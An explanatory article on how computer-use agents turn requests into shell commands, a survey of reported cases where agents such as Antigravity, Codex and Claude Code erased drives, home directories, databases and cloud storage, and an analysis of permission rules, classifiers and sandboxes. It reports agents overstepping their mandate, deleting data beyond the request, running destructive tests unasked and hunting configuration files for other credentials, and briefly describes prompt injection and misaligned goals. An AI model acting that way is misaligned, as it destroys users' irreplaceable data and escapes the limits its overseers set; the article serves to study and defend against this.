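# Specifying prohibited actions for AI agents that operate a computer, and why dangerous operations cannot be fully listed

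## How an agent acts on a computer and where a rule can stop it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a general-purpose computer by running commands, editing files, or clicking and typing. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can work in a terminal, the text window in which people type commands, where they can do nearly everything their users can do. With this access, some agents have deleted files that their users wanted to keep. Developers have responded with rules about which actions an agent may take. These rules take many forms, including lists of forbidden commands, questions to the user, a second model that reviews each action, and limits in the operating system. How each one works depends on what happens between a user's request and a change on the disk.

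A user building a web shop might tell an agent to "clear the project cache". A cache stores files, such as compiled code or downloaded images, so that a program doesn't have to produce or fetch them again. Clearing a cache is routine because the program can rebuild the files, but one agent erased a user's whole D: drive while doing it.

### From the request to the disk

The model takes in text and produces text. A program around it, called the harness, does everything else, including accessing the disk. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer that provides the model's tools and manages the text the model receives. In Anthropic's product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

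The harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the contents for Codex: descriptions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask for permission, and a note of the current directory and the user's shell. The user's request comes after these.

The model then produces either a closing message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. For the shell tool, the inputs include a command and the directory to run it in. For the cache request, an agent would probably start with `ls`, which lists files, to find the cache. After the harness returns the listing, the next tool call might give the command `rm -rf cache` and the directory `/home/ana/shop`.

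Nothing has happened to the files yet. The model "only proposes a tool call" and cannot execute it (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). It learned to propose tool calls during training, from examples of tools being used and the results.

Ordinary software then carries out the command. OpenAI's *Local shell* describes a tool for which developers write their own code to run the model's commands on the local machine and send back the output. That code passes the command line to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell splits the line into words, fills in any variables and wildcards, and starts the program `rm` with the remaining words as its arguments. `rm` has no direct access to the disk, so for each file it sends a request called `unlink` to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether `rm` has permission to remove the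 file. If so, the kernel changes the filesystem, the structure that records which files exist and where their contents are stored.

The harness adds the tool's output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model produces a message with no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. Larger tasks take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before returning control to the user. A user who typed one sentence may never look at most of the commands the agent runs.

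### Files, paths and roots

Files sit in directories (folders), which can sit inside other directories, forming a tree. A path gives the route to one place in the tree. An absolute path such as `/home/ana/shop/cache` starts at the top. A relative path such as `cache` starts at the working directory, which is the shell's current location, so the same relative path can refer to different places at different times.

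Linux and macOS have a single directory tree. Its top is the filesystem root, written `/`, and additional disks appear as branches. Windows gives each drive its own tree, with a drive root such as `C:\` or `D:\` at the top. A user's home directory, which many shells abbreviate to `~`, holds that user's documents, settings and login keys. Anthropic counts the filesystem root, drive roots, the home directory and the working directory among the "critical paths" whose removal gets special checks in Claude Code.

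A single character in a path can change which directory a command removes. On Windows, the command for removing a directory is `rd` or `rmdir`. Microsoft documents that a path beginning with a backslash starts at the drive root, regardless of the current directory. If the shell's current directory is `D:\work\shop`, where the shop's files are, `cache` means the shop's cache, `\cache` means a directory at the top of the drive, and a backslash alone means the drive itself.

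### Recursive and forced deletion

By default, `rm` removes files but not directories, and `rd` removes only empty directories. A cache usually consists of many files in nested directories, so anyone clearing one adds options to override these limits.

With `-r` (recursive), `rm` removes a directory and everything below it. With `-f` (force), it ignores missing files and never prompts, according to the Linux manual's *rm(1)*. The Windows counterparts are `/s`, for the whole tree, and `/q`, for quiet. Microsoft advises users to move or back up important files before using `/q`. By default, the common Linux version of `rm` will not remove `/`, but it has no such protection for the home directory.

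Developers type these options every day, so their presence in a command does not indicate that something is wrong. The length of a command also does not indicate how much it will affect. A recursive deletion removes everything under its starting directory, so the choice of that directory alone determines whether it deletes forty stale images or every document on a drive.

When a user presses Delete in the graphical file manager, it moves the file into a special folder, the recycle bin. `rm` and `rd` skip that step and remove the file directly through the operating system, so it won't be in the bin, where many users expect to find deleted files. Microsoft's *How to bypass the Recycle Bin when deleting files*, a note from the Windows 95 era, recommends the command prompt for this purpose and warns that nobody can recover the files afterwards.

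A deleted file can sometimes be recovered, at least in part. According to the Linux manual page *unlink(2)*, an `unlink` request removes a file's name. If that was the file's last name and no program has the file open, the system deletes the file and frees its space for reuse. The old contents can stay on the disk until something overwrites them, which is why, according to the manual page for `rm`, a person with enough expertise or time might recover some of them. A user cannot count on this, because a running computer keeps writing to its disk.

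### An agent has its user's rights

When the kernel receives an `unlink` request, it checks the user ID of the program that sent it. A program normally inherits its user ID from the program that started it, so when the user starts the harness, the harness starts the shell, and the shell starts `rm`, all three run under the user's ID. The kernel therefore handles the request the same way whether the user typed the command or a model proposed it. As Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

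This arrangement protects some files much better than others. An ordinary user usually has no right to delete the operating system's files, so an agent running under that user's ID cannot delete them either. But the user, and therefore the agent, can delete the contents of the home directory and often those of a second drive. These may include files that have no other copy, such as family photographs, while system files can be reinstalled, though doing so is tedious.

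### The text of a command and its effect

A command is a line of text, and its effect is the change it makes to the computer's state. People who write rules usually care about the effect, but before a command runs, they can see only its text.

If a directory called `build` contains only the file `old.log`, both `rm build/old.log` and `find build -type f -delete` will remove it. The second command searches the directory and deletes every regular file in it. Both are ordinary commands, and Anthropic's permissions documentation uses the second as an example of one a user might want to approve. They have little text in common but leave the filesystem in the same state.

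Chen and Lin (2026) make this distinction exact in *One Goal, Many Commands*. They take *S* to be the set of all possible states of some part of the computer, such as its filesystem. An operation is then a function *o*: *S* → *S* that maps the state before a command to the state after it, *s′* = *o*(*s*). Two commands perform the same operation if they produce the same final state from every starting state. A rule against a command is also a function, but it takes the command's name and arguments as input, not the computer's state, and returns yes or no.

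The same command can also have different effects depending on where it runs. `rm -rf cache` clears a cache in `/home/ana/shop`, but it would destroy the only scans of old receipts in a directory where someone had stored them under the name `cache`. To judge a command by its effect, a reviewer has to predict that effect using facts that are not in the command.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

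Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous and illustrates them partly with examples from the company's internal incident log.

An overeager agent pursues the right goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one logged case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In another logged case, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. An overeager agent given the cache request might notice that the cache is small and also delete the project's downloaded libraries to free more space.

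An honest mistake is an error about what an action will affect. The agent believes a resource is a test copy when other people rely on it, or that someone else's branch is its own. In the cache example, the agent might pick a directory that several projects share. Honest mistakes can overlap with overeagerness. Anthropic's log describes an agent that deleted remote branches because it misread an instruction. The company classifies this as overeagerness, but it could equally be called a mistake.

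In a prompt injection, someone tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in a file, web page or other content that it reads. This is possible because the harness puts tool output into the same prompt as the user's words. The user who asked the agent to empty the cache then gets an action that serves the attacker instead.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic described its reviewing system, which then ran on Sonnet 4.6, it reported that it did not see this behavior in practice but evaluated each new model for it.

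Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. A rule based only on the action does not have to establish the cause. But the information needed to catch a dangerous action depends on its cause. Catching overeagerness requires knowing what the user authorised, while catching an honest mistake requires knowing what the path or branch actually refers to, which the user's words may not reveal.

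### Where a rule can stand and what it can answer

A rule can first be set in the model's training or instructions, before any command exists. A user can write "never delete anything outside this project" in the request or in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of a session. Training and instructions influence what the model proposes, but they do not change what the harness will run. Anthropic states explicitly that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules.

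The harness is the next place where a rule can stop an action. It holds the proposed command as text and can refuse to pass it on or hand the decision to a reviewer. If the reviewer is the user, a permission prompt shows the command, a short description such as "Run the test suite", and options to approve it once, approve it and similar commands from then on, or refuse it. The reviewer can also be a classifier, which here means a second model that reads the proposed action and decides whether to block it.

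The last place a rule can stop an action is the operating system, after the command has started. The kernel has no record of what the user asked for, but it receives the actual path of each file. Developers can use a sandbox, which gives an agent's programs fewer rights than the user has. Anthropic distinguishes this from a permission mode, which determines whether the agent asks before it acts, while a sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs.

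A rule in the harness can deny an action, hold it for the user's approval, or allow it. OpenAI's *Rules*, which covers commands that Codex tries to run outside its sandbox, calls these options "forbidden", "prompt" and "allow". The kernel has no equivalent of "prompt", so an `unlink` request either succeeds or fails.

When several rules match a command, Codex and Claude Code both apply the strictest. Codex compares the results of all the matching rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. An allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a deny rule. If the shop's developer denies every command that begins with `rm` and separately allows `rm -rf cache`, Claude Code will still refuse to run `rm -rf cache`.

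Many commands match no rule. In the general scheme that Chen and Lin describe for terminal agents, "ask" applies to any command the other two lists don't cover. In Claude Code, the handling depends on the permission mode. Manual mode asks the user about most of these commands, while auto mode sends most of them to the classifier.

A denial blocks one command but usually does not stop the task. The harness sends the model a rejection message in place of the command's output. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

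## Cases in which agents deleted drives, home directories and databases

Since late 2025, users of several companies' agents have reported losing whole drives, home directories and live databases. Most of the evidence comes from users' forum posts, videos and copies of logs. Some of the explanations come from the agents, which answered when users asked what had gone wrong. An agent may have a real log to read, but it can also make up a plausible story, so a logged command is better evidence than the agent's explanation for it. The cases show what kinds of mistake happen but not how often, because people post about a lost drive and not about a clean-up that went well.

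### Erased drives on Windows

An agent in Antigravity, Google's program for writing software with AI, erased a user's D: drive while clearing a cache. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) dates the loss to 27 November 2025. According to How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025), the user was a photographer and graphic designer who wanted a small application for rating photos and sorting them into folders. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. That path is the root of the drive, so the command deleted everything on it, not just a project folder such as `.vite`, a web development tool's cache. The user tried the recovery program Recuva, but it could not restore most of the lost media files.

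The permission setting is less certain than the command that ran. Antigravity's Turbo mode runs terminal commands without asking the user to approve each one. The user mentioned Turbo mode in the title of a video about the loss, included in TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, and a commenter on the original post claimed to be able to reproduce the fault only in that mode. The user also said that Antigravity never asked for access to the whole drive. When asked whether it had permission to delete the files, the agent answered that it "absolutely" did not. That is true in the sense that the user wanted to delete only a cache, but if Turbo mode was on, the harness had permission to run the command. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating.

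Other users later reported erased C: drives, which usually hold Windows. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a loss on 21 July 2026. After a download error, the user told Antigravity to stop, delete the working folders it had created in that session and start again. In a message the user copied into the thread, the agent gave its command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which targets the root of the current drive. The user first blamed automatic execution, but later said the tool had asked for approval so often that they got used to granting it. The user also first called decades of files unrecoverable, but later reported that cloud copies had restored most of them. Two other users replied that whoever grants an agent automatic execution is responsible for the result.

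In *Antigravity Delete My C*, Alves reported losing a C: drive for the second time in about two months, this time on a different computer. Alves had asked the agent only to close any programs that were using a project folder. The post does not include the command the agent ran, so the cause is unclear. Google apologised, said it had escalated the problem to its internal teams and asked for a report through the application's feedback tool. Another user in the thread reported the same loss and wrote that it never happened again after they turned off the agent's access to files outside the project.

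Codex users have reported similar losses on Windows. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a case in which Codex was asked to remove `pycache` folders, which hold temporary Python files, and a misplaced backslash in a script made it erase the drive. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student reported losing 700 GB after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project directory. The student realized that Codex was working through the whole C: drive only when permission errors appeared. Another user in the thread, who lost about 240 GB from a D: drive, said they had given Codex unrestricted access because it could not create files inside its sandbox without running Python scripts.

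### Home directories removed by Claude

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had erased the home directory of a Mac. The user had asked it to clean up packages in an old repository. When the user later gave Claude the log, it identified the command as `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (quoted in Willison, 2025). The first three targets belonged to the project, and the fourth was the home directory.

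Docker, a company that offers sandboxes for agents, gives the fullest account of the damage. The user lost documents, settings and the keychain, where macOS stores passwords, and Claude Code could no longer log in. Recovery failed because the Mac had a solid-state drive, which can clear freed space soon after a deletion. Docker suggests several possible reasons why the model added `~/` but settles on none. It also discusses at length the option to turn off Claude Code's approval prompts, but does not say that this user had turned them off.

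Docker describes two earlier reports in which Claude Code removed a home directory in other ways. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the filesystem root on a Linux system inside Windows. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system directories, but every file the user owned was gone. Wolak had left the approval prompts on. According to Docker, the permission system failed to detect what the command would expand to before the user approved it. Anthropic labelled the report a bug and a security matter.

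In the other report, from November 2025, Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory named `~`. Removing that directory was reasonable, but when Claude Code later tried to do so with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced `~` with the path of the real home directory. Claude Code now has special checks for removing a home directory.

These losses also happen outside programming. In early 2026, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. Docker reports that he gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, using terminal commands that skipped the Trash. He recovered them because Apple's cloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days.

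*Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) recounts a later case, which began in August 2026 when Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a way to stop agents from filling `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. Fable wrote a script and then, without being asked, began a critical review of it. During the review, Anthropic's safety system switched the session to older models, ending with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside `/tmp` could lead a deletion to files elsewhere, so it wrote a delete script that was supposed to refuse any target outside `/tmp`. It tested the script on the real home directory, and the script deleted the directory instead of refusing.

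Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the failure to a "variable collision" and reports that a week of work was lost. Guillemot recovered some of the lost files from online copies and fragments on the disk. The model had identified a real danger and written a check for it, but testing the check on a directory of disposable files would have revealed the same fault without losing valuable data.

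### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and complaints followed within days. Matt Shumer, the head of the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this happened during a clean-up task. The developer Joey Kudish also lost files but had backups. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one developer saw the damage begin after Sol had finished the requested task.

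Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex ran in Full Access mode without a sandbox or auto-review. The model would try to change `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, then delete `$HOME` by mistake. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Full Access as a mode that removes friction at the expense of oversight. Under auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

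`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. It normally holds the path of the user's home directory, where many programs look for their settings. A developer who wants to test a program without touching those settings can point `HOME` at an empty temporary directory and delete that directory afterwards. The deletion command may identify the directory only as `$HOME`, which the shell replaces with the variable's current value. If the change to `HOME` never took effect, or applied only in a shell that has since closed, the command deletes the real home directory. Sottiaux did not specify in the statement which of these happened.

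Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects this error to Shumer's Mac. Vaughan goes further than OpenAI and asserts that every reported deletion happened in Full Access mode without a sandbox. Sottiaux said only that this was "most commonly" the case, which is a safer claim. The posts by Shumer, Kudish and a third developer, as quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, do not mention permission settings. Сизов also cautions that a few posts are not statistical proof that the model was at fault. OpenAI called the incidents rare, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, but no one can calculate a rate from a handful of reports without knowing the number of sessions.

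Before the release, OpenAI had warned of a different problem in its system card, the document that reports its tests of the model. It said the model tended to treat actions as permitted unless the user had clearly forbidden them. Сизов relays one example in which a user told Sol to delete three named cloud machines and Sol could not find them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the card describes the model looking for alternatives and taking destructive actions when it could have asked the user. Instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. Correcting the value of `$HOME` would not prevent this overeagerness.

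In July, Sottiaux promised a full post-mortem and said that the deletions should not happen even in Full Access mode. Techzine lists the immediate measures as a change to the developer message (standing instructions that Codex gives the model), efforts to guide users toward safer permission settings, and unspecified extra safeguards. Later news summaries describe more specific changes. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), published on 20 August, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also closed off a way users could enter Full Access mode unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also reports an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and further safety training.

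The instruction and the training make the model less likely to propose the command, while the target check can stop the command after the model proposes it. To catch the `$HOME` mistake, the check has to use the variable's value at the moment of deletion, because the name is the same whether it refers to a temporary directory or the user's actual home directory.

### Databases, cloud storage and servers

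The third developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database, the live one used by a running service. Vaughan reports that Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Integration tests check a program together with the services it uses, and a destructive one may empty a database so that each test starts from a known state, which is normal on a test copy. This description is based on Lemos's own posts, and Sottiaux's explanation about `$HOME` does not account for the loss.

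dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss* reports a loss in Amazon's S3, a cloud service that stores files in containers called buckets. A developer wanted to remove hundreds of gigabytes of files that had piled up through old bugs. Codex wrote a script that was meant to read the list of files in use from a database, compare it with the contents of the bucket and delete the rest. Of 3 TB of user data, 34 KB remained. The data was later saved. A script like this sends its deletion requests over the network to Amazon, so `rm` never runs and the local kernel never receives an `unlink` request for the stored files.

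An agent can also damage a server when no one has asked it to clean anything up. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger reports that Codex, running the newer GPT-6 Sol, damaged systemd, the software that starts and supervises a Linux server's services. The user put the cost at more than $10,000.

### What a rule has to handle

Most of these users had asked the agent to delete something, so a reviewer who checked only whether the user wanted a deletion would have approved many of the worst commands. The reviewer also has to check that the command's target matches the request, and in several cases the two differed by a few characters. A rule that always refused `rmdir /s /q` and `rm -rf` would also block the clean-ups that the users wanted.

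A command may not spell out the path it targets. A rule that compares the command's text with a list of protected directories can miss `$HOME`, `~` and a lone backslash unless it first works out the path as the shell would.

Asking the user is only a partial safeguard. Wolak's approval prompts were on, and *CRITICAL BUG* describes how its author approved requests out of habit after long stretches of routine work. Users also can't count on stopping a deletion once it has started. TechRadar's headline about an alleged Claude Code incident, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, implies a rate of more than 460 files a second.

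Rules for shell commands also don't cover deletions that happen inside another program. The shell receives only a command to start the S3 script, and it may receive only a command to run the tests when one of them is destructive. Preventing these deletions requires checking the code before it runs or limiting what the program can delete from the database or bucket.

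## From a harm to a written rule

Most people would agree that an agent should not destroy its user's files. A harness cannot apply this principle directly because it doesn't specify which files count or which commands destroy them. A developer has to turn it into a rule that a program, a classifier or a person can check a proposed action against. This takes several choices, and each one can let some bad actions through or block some good ones.

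### The choices behind a rule

A developer starts by naming the loss to prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as "deletion or corruption of data", which covers an agent deleting a spreadsheet or filling it with nonsense. The phrase also covers deletions that do no lasting damage because the user has a backup. A developer who worries only about permanent loss can write a narrower description, but then has to say what makes a loss permanent.

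The rule also has to specify what it protects. The web shop's folder might hold source code, scanned receipts and a cache, and a rule that protected everything in it would stop the agent from clearing the cache. The developer could list the folders that matter, but someone would have to update the list whenever the project changed. A description such as "files that existed before the session" needs no updating, though whoever applies it has to find out which files fit it.

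Then the developer has to decide which actions cause the loss. OpenAI warns that simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask dangerous operations, and it gives four commands as examples. One is `rm -rf`, and the other three belong to Git, a program that records the history of a project's code. `git reset --hard` discards changes that the user has not yet saved to that history. A developer who thinks of the loss only as deleting files might write a rule about `rm` and leave out the Git commands.

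Most rules need to state when the action is acceptable. Deleting a file, for example, may be acceptable if the user asked for it or if the agent is removing a temporary file it just made.

The developer also has to choose what happens when an action matches a rule. Refusing makes sense for actions that almost nobody wants. Asking is better when the answer depends on something only the user knows, but it takes up the user's attention. Logging doesn't stop the action, so it is enough only if someone can undo the damage later. These responses can be combined. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code adds it to a list of recent blocks, where the user can approve it for another try. For some dangerous removals, Claude Code asks the user in the terminal and denies the command if there is no answer within two minutes, so that an unattended session can continue.

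### One harm at four levels of precision

The wordings in Claude Code's documentation that bear on permanent file loss vary widely in precision. The examples below involve Ana, the web shop's developer, and treat each wording as if it were the only one in force.

| Wording | Who or what can apply it | A harmless act it blocks | A harmful act it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that "escalates beyond your request" | A person or classifier that has read the request | After clearing the cache as asked, the agent also deletes an empty folder | Ana asks the agent to delete `old-scans`, forgetting that it holds her only copies of last year's receipts |
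| "Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session" | A person or classifier; a program could check the dates but usually not the backups | The agent deletes a three-year-old error log that nobody will read again | The agent deletes photo captions that Ana dictated this afternoon and that it saved in a new file |
| A forced recursive delete whose target is a variable that the conversation never assigned | A classifier that has the session's commands; a program could do part of the work | The agent deletes a scratch folder through a variable that Ana set in her shell's startup file | The agent mistakes a folder of original photos for duplicates and deletes it by its full path |
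| Removal of a drive root such as `C:\` | A program that reads the target's path | The agent wipes the drive of a disposable virtual machine that Ana is about to discard | The agent deletes `D:\work\receipts`, which has no other copy |

The broad aim covers the most cases because it applies equally to files, databases and cloud storage, including services that did not exist when Anthropic wrote it. But an agent following it checks whether an action matches the request, not what the action could destroy, so the aim doesn't help when the request itself is the mistake.

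Whether a file existed before the session is easier to check than intent, because a harness could list the files when the session starts. The test works as a proxy because older files are more likely to be the user's own work, and newer ones are more likely to be the agent's by-products. It fails when the user and the agent produce something valuable together during the session. The word "irreversibly" is harder for a program to check, because the program would need to know about every backup.

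The rule mentions variables because, as Anthropic explains, the classifier can't tell what a command would delete without seeing the variable's assignment. A match therefore means the classifier lacks information, and the deletion may be safe. The block clears if the user names the exact path, or if Claude runs the command again with the actual path written into it. Writing out the path doesn't make the deletion safer, but it lets the classifier judge whether it is safe.

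This wording can still miss an error about a variable's value. OpenAI said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that GPT-5.6 had tried to redefine `$HOME` before deleting it by mistake. Under this wording, a variable counts as assigned if the conversation contains an assignment, even one that failed or had lapsed by the time of the deletion. Claude Code has separate checks for the home directory.

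A program can check almost instantly whether a delete command names a drive root, and it will give the same answer every time. On an ordinary computer, running a command that matches would almost certainly be disastrous. The command that erased the photographer's D: drive named a drive root, so this check could have stopped it. But most of the files people care about are several folders down, and an agent can delete them one folder at a time without naming the root.

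Developers can use more than one level of precision. Claude Code uses all four wordings, and when it detects that a removal targets a critical path, it handles that removal before it reaches the classifier.

### The same deletion can be routine or catastrophic

Suppose the agent proposes `rm -rf old-scans`. If it created that folder ten minutes ago while testing an image converter, it is cleaning up its own files. Anthropic allows for this in the classifier's default rules, which let Claude delete the exact jobs (programs running on a shared cluster of computers) that it created earlier in the session. The rules are stricter about shared temporary folders, where the classifier blocks deletions that select files by pattern or age. A named path is safer because a pattern can also match files that belong to other programs.

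The folder might belong to a colleague who uses the same disk. Anthropic describes a case where a user told an agent to "cancel my job" without saying which job. The agent looked through the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although someone else could have owned it.

If Ana writes "delete `old-scans`", she names both the action and its target, while "tidy up the scans" leaves both to the agent. Anthropic requires its classifier to lift a block only after the user has approved the specific action and target. "You can force-push" does not let an agent overwrite a branch on the shared server, because the user has to name the branch. An approval normally covers only one action.

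Judging consent is difficult even with these instructions. Anthropic reviewed dangerous actions that its classifier had let through. In most of them, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to force-push.

Losing the scans would be much less serious if there were a second copy. Nick Davidov recovered his family's photos from a cloud copy, but a reviewer could not have learned from the deletion command that this copy existed. Before a command such as `rm -rf` or `git reset --hard` that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any. This is useful for code, but people often keep scans and photographs outside Git. Git also usually stores its history in a hidden folder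 inside the project, so deleting the whole project removes the history too unless there is a copy elsewhere.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long studied the same trade-off. In their terms, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because whoever applies it must judge what is excessive. In this narrower sense, the check for `C:\` is a rule and "escalates beyond your request" is a standard.

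In a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases that the word alone cannot decide. "Destroying" a file has a penumbra too. It is debatable whether an agent destroys Ana's photographs if it compresses them to a lower quality, or moves them to a folder where she will never look.

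Lon Fuller replied to Hart with a case that falls within the core. Some citizens want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is hard to see why anyone would want the rule to keep it out. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it prohibits harmless cases like this one, and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones, as the vehicle rule would miss someone galloping through the park on a horse.

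Anthropic uses exceptions for cases like Fuller's truck, where a block rule "technically matches but the action is benign". One example is installing software packages that the project already lists. To reduce under-inclusion, Anthropic also has a catch-all rule for deletions that no more specific rule covers. Under this rule, the classifier blocks Claude from deleting a stateful resource (one that holds data) if Claude did not create it in the session and the user did not name it.

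Louis Kaplow analysed the costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). For Kaplow, the difference is when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before people act, while judges do it for a standard afterwards. A rule therefore tends to cost more to write, and a standard tends to cost more each time someone applies it. Let *F*ᵣ and *F*ₛ be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and *c*ᵣ and *c*ₛ the costs of applying each one once. If both make equally costly errors, the rule is cheaper over *n* uses when

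*n* > (*F*ᵣ − *F*ₛ) / (*c*ₛ − *c*ᵣ).

Suppose a path check costs $20,000 more to write than a sentence for a classifier, and each classifier call costs one cent more than running the check. The path check becomes cheaper overall after two million commands. This favours precise rules for commands that agents run constantly and standards for rare and varied dangers, such as the script that nearly emptied a cloud storage bucket.

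Kaplow also pointed out that a rule does not have to be simple. Lawmakers can write in as many distinctions as a judge would draw, if they are willing to do the work. Over-inclusion therefore depends partly on how much effort the writer puts in. For an agent, though, the harness cannot read some of the relevant facts, and adding detail to the rule does not make them available.

The comparison with law is limited because a judge applies a standard after an accident, when the damage is known. A classifier has to decide before the command runs, so it must predict the damage as well as judge whether the action is reasonable. Standards lose some of their advantage when the person or model applying them has little more information than the person who wrote them.

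Standards are also less dependable over a long session. If a user says "don't push", Claude Code's classifier treats it as a reason to block any push. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a user needs a guarantee.

### What developers ask of the model itself

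Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. On this subject they mostly set standards, and the model that proposes an action also applies them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the model to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action proportionate to the goal. It listed deleting files on a user's computer, buying tickets and sending emails as side effects, but did not single out any folder or command.

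OpenAI illustrated the principle with a user who asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved answer, the model offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This is a cautious reading, since the user explicitly asked for deletion, and it requires another message from them. In the same document, OpenAI warned that asking users to confirm too many trivial actions could teach them to approve everything, so the model has to decide which requests need a question.

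The 2025 document also proposed a way to put these judgements in a form a machine could check. OpenAI wanted the user and the model to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that set out which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop and ask. The model could not leave that scope even if leaving seemed best for the user. OpenAI proposed storing the scope as a record with fields for the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the deadline, so that the platform could enforce it. A free-text field would hold whatever did not fit elsewhere. For example, "Only delete files in the cache" could become a tool constraint, but "don't delete anything I'd miss" would have to remain as free text.

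OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version describes minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This combines something close to a rule, the firm boundaries, with a standard, the attention to consequences. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

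In the revision, OpenAI also moved the guidance on side effects from root level, which users and developers cannot override, to user level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, but also reports that Claude Opus did not think it made a practical difference, given what users could already do. There is a good case for the change, because the files usually belong to the user, who may want them deleted without a backup or a discussion. But a user can also waive the caution without knowing what the agent is about to delete.

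One related instruction, which stayed at root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Without it, a model that mistook a real computer for a simulation might be careless with the disk.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on the model's judgement. It says Claude should consider how severe and how reversible a harm would be, and should take special care before destructive actions when working autonomously, since pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have increased this difference. He also criticises many of OpenAI's new examples because their answers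 are too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters more for a standard than for a rule, because what a standard requires is shown largely through examples, as it is through past judgments in law.

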